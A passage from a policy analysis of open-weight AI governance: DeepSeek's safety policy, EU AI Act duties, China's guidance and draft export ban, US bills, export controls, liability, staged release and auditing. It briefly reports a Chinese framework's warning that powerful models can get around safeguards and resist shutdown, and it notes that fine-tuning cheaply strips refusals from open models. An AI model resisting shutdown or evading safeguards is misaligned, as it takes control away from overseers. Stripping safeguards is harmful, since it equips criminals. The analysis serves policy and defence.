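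A relative threshold can also become stricter. Liu reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If closed developers slow down while DeepSeek continues, DeepSeek will reach the frontier sooner and more of its models will be L3. It would then have to choose between following its own rule and publishing the best model in the world.

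DeepSeek itself would check whether it had followed the rule. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps an internal record of the margin of safety required at L3. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, which makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has crossed one. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

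Even so, critics can now hold DeepSeek to the commitments in its policy. The company has promised to publish a summary of test results and its reasons for each release, and it has already paid Concordia AI for an outside evaluation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies, and none was Chinese.

### What European law requires

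The European Union's AI Act does not forbid publishing model weights. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

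A threshold based on training effort misses some capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At the rate assumed earlier for a high-end chip, 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a quarter of the threshold. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that one of the best American open models of 2025 would not have qualified automatically.

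Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It names four risks that they must always assess, which are nearly the same as DeepSeek's, except that the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign it agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they distribute the model. Read strictly, this commitment is very demanding for an open model, because no published defence reliably withstands a determined attacker. The code also mentions withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard. Small developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that anyone can copy and that is based mainly on the code.

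People who modify a model can take on a developer's duties too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold exempts a company that adapts a model to its own documents, but also almost everyone who strips safeguards. Even the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a thousandth of the original computing. Criminal law still applies to someone who uses the altered copy in an attack, but under the AI Act the original developer has to plan for such changes.

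Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could comply within hours, but the developer of an open model could only take down its own listing. The Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, including through public download sites. The threat of a fine will matter more to a company with European customers than to one that only offers downloads there.

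### China's guidance and its draft export ban

Chinese regulation has mostly covered public online services inside the country, which left developers fairly free to publish weights on international platforms. In September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Actualno reports that it is the first official Chinese document to warn that the most powerful models can get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. The framework is guidance and does not prohibit releasing weights.

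Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in official attitudes. The timing is consistent with that, but DeepSeek had other reasons to act, including the draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If that draft becomes law and covers published weights, it would be the strongest control on open models anywhere, because the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company before it uploads the weights.

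The Chinese government also has reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, though they saw no guarantee that this support would last. If China does restrict releases, it may do so as much to keep an advantage within the country as to prevent misuse abroad.

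### Washington's competing proposals

The United States has no federal law on whether developers may publish weights. Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

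These differences matter more for open models than for closed ones, because a regulator that can only act after release can switch off a hosted model but can do almost nothing about published weights. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would let the government act while it could still prevent the first copy from spreading. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so open equivalents of today's best closed models would probably appear well before then.

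Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make blocking a model much harder. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Waiting for a ruling is tolerable if the model stays on a company's servers, but the developer of an open model might release the weights before the judge decided, unless the law required it to wait.

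California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, Tam notes in *United States*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal legislation may get further once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

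The most detailed congressional work on open models treats them mainly as a problem of dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which US carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Models may be harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them. The American coding tool Cursor, for example, has its own model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

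The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and a ban on using federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees also want a national open-weight programme with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training.

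Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, prefers the last idea. Companies use Chinese models because they perform well and can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much per token, so a ban without an alternative would be expensive. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. Uren finds the report vague about the specific security risks and notes that DoorDash already treats everything a model produces as untrusted.

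Few of these recommendations address the misuse of open weights. Keeping Chinese models out of government offices may protect the government from hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier, but criminals can still download the models. Refusals would be just as easy to remove from an equally capable American open model. The government could make funding for such a model conditional on a worst-case test.

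### Export controls and liability

Export controls work best on physical goods such as chips, which have to pass through customs, because anyone can copy a file across a border in minutes. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights, reflecting the fact that border controls can't contain a file once it is public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

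Controls on chips act earlier, by limiting which models developers can train. Amodei favours them for that reason, arguing that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips. In November the Commerce Department announced a rule barring Chinese companies from renting AI chips remotely, which had been a way around the earlier limits. Chip controls can slow a developer, but they restrict harmless training along with dangerous training, and they don't affect models that already exist.

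A government can require a licence for weights, but it can enforce the licence only against people within its jurisdiction. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order to refuse a Chinese model, but Alibaba runs a similar platform, ModelScope, in China. Users would lose some convenience and American companies would probably comply, but a determined attacker would download the same file elsewhere.

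Liability has the same problem, but it does give a developer who expects to pay for damage a reason to test the model before anyone is hurt, without a regulator having to specify how. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That fits an agent that attacks a stranger's network by itself better than a criminal who removes a model's safeguards and directs the attack. The criminal's victim would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the removal, that it made a difference and that the attacker could not easily have used another model. If the developer is in China and has no assets abroad, the victim might win in court and still collect no money.

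Courts can more easily reach the companies that host or build on a model. Making these companies liable would encourage them to choose tested models and run filters, whatever country the weights came from. But if they had to pay for every harm that involved an open model, some would stop offering open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights, meaning legal protection for those who meet its terms. This protection would be worth having if a developer had to pass an independent worst-case test to get it, because protection without that test would remove the main reason to be careful.

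### Between publishing and withholding

A developer can also publish later, to fewer people or in a weaker form. Z.ai and Moonshot have each hosted a model for about two weeks before publishing its weights. Moonshot's delay gave British and American government testers time to assess Kimi K3, but the company had already announced a date for the weights, so withholding them after a bad result would have meant breaking a public promise. A staged release gives more protection if the developer names the test results that would stop the next stage and leaves the date open.

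Delaying release helps more in cyber than in biology, but two weeks is short when many organisations need months to install updates. Defenders also gain little beyond a warning unless the developer gives them the model during the delay.

Managed access gives a model only to approved users. If those users receive the weights, a single leak can make the model available to everyone else. In 2023, Meta gave the first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Hosting the model avoids this problem because the weights never leave the developer's machines. But a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to another company can't use a hosted model to process them, and the Hugging Face investigators could have relied on one only if someone had approved them beforehand.

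| Option | What the developer still controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host first, publish later | Everything until the weights are out | Pressure to keep an announced date |
| Host for approved users only | The weights and the filters | Excludes users who can't share their data or pass the checks |
| Give approved users the weights | Contracts with those users | One leak makes the release public |
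| Publish a reduced model, host the full one | The full model | Attackers may retrain what the developer removed |

The last option probably offers the best balance for knowledge that few honest users need, such as hazardous virology. It works less well for hacking. Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its offensive skill.

A sensible rule combining these ideas would have the developer withhold the weights if its worst-case test crossed a fixed danger threshold and no equally useful model was already public. It could host the model in the meantime and reconsider when defences improved. A developer that published the weights because an equally useful model was already public would have to name that model. The threshold should be especially low for biology, where a mistake could kill the most people.

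### Who can check a developer's claims

Any such rule needs someone outside the company to check the result before publication. The US government's testing centre was an obvious candidate, and its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are among the best public evidence on open models. But AP's November 2026 article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

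The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped appearing. Some findings still became public after that, including its September judgement of GLM-5.3. But a conclusion is much less useful without the full report, because outsiders can't see which attacks the testers tried or how close the model came to a threshold.

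Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. Private advice to the president might help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but it would do little to help companies decide whether to use a model or foreign governments decide whether to trust the centre's findings.

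Private auditors may fill part of the gap. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. For an open model, the auditors would need the weights before release. The developer's choice of auditor also matters, because an auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Chinese developers have published very little that anyone could check. Actualno cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31 models. Many of the rest may have been too weak to need testing. With open weights, anyone with the hardware can repeat a developer's tests on the model itself, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. But they can do this only after the weights are public, when it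 is too late to withhold them.
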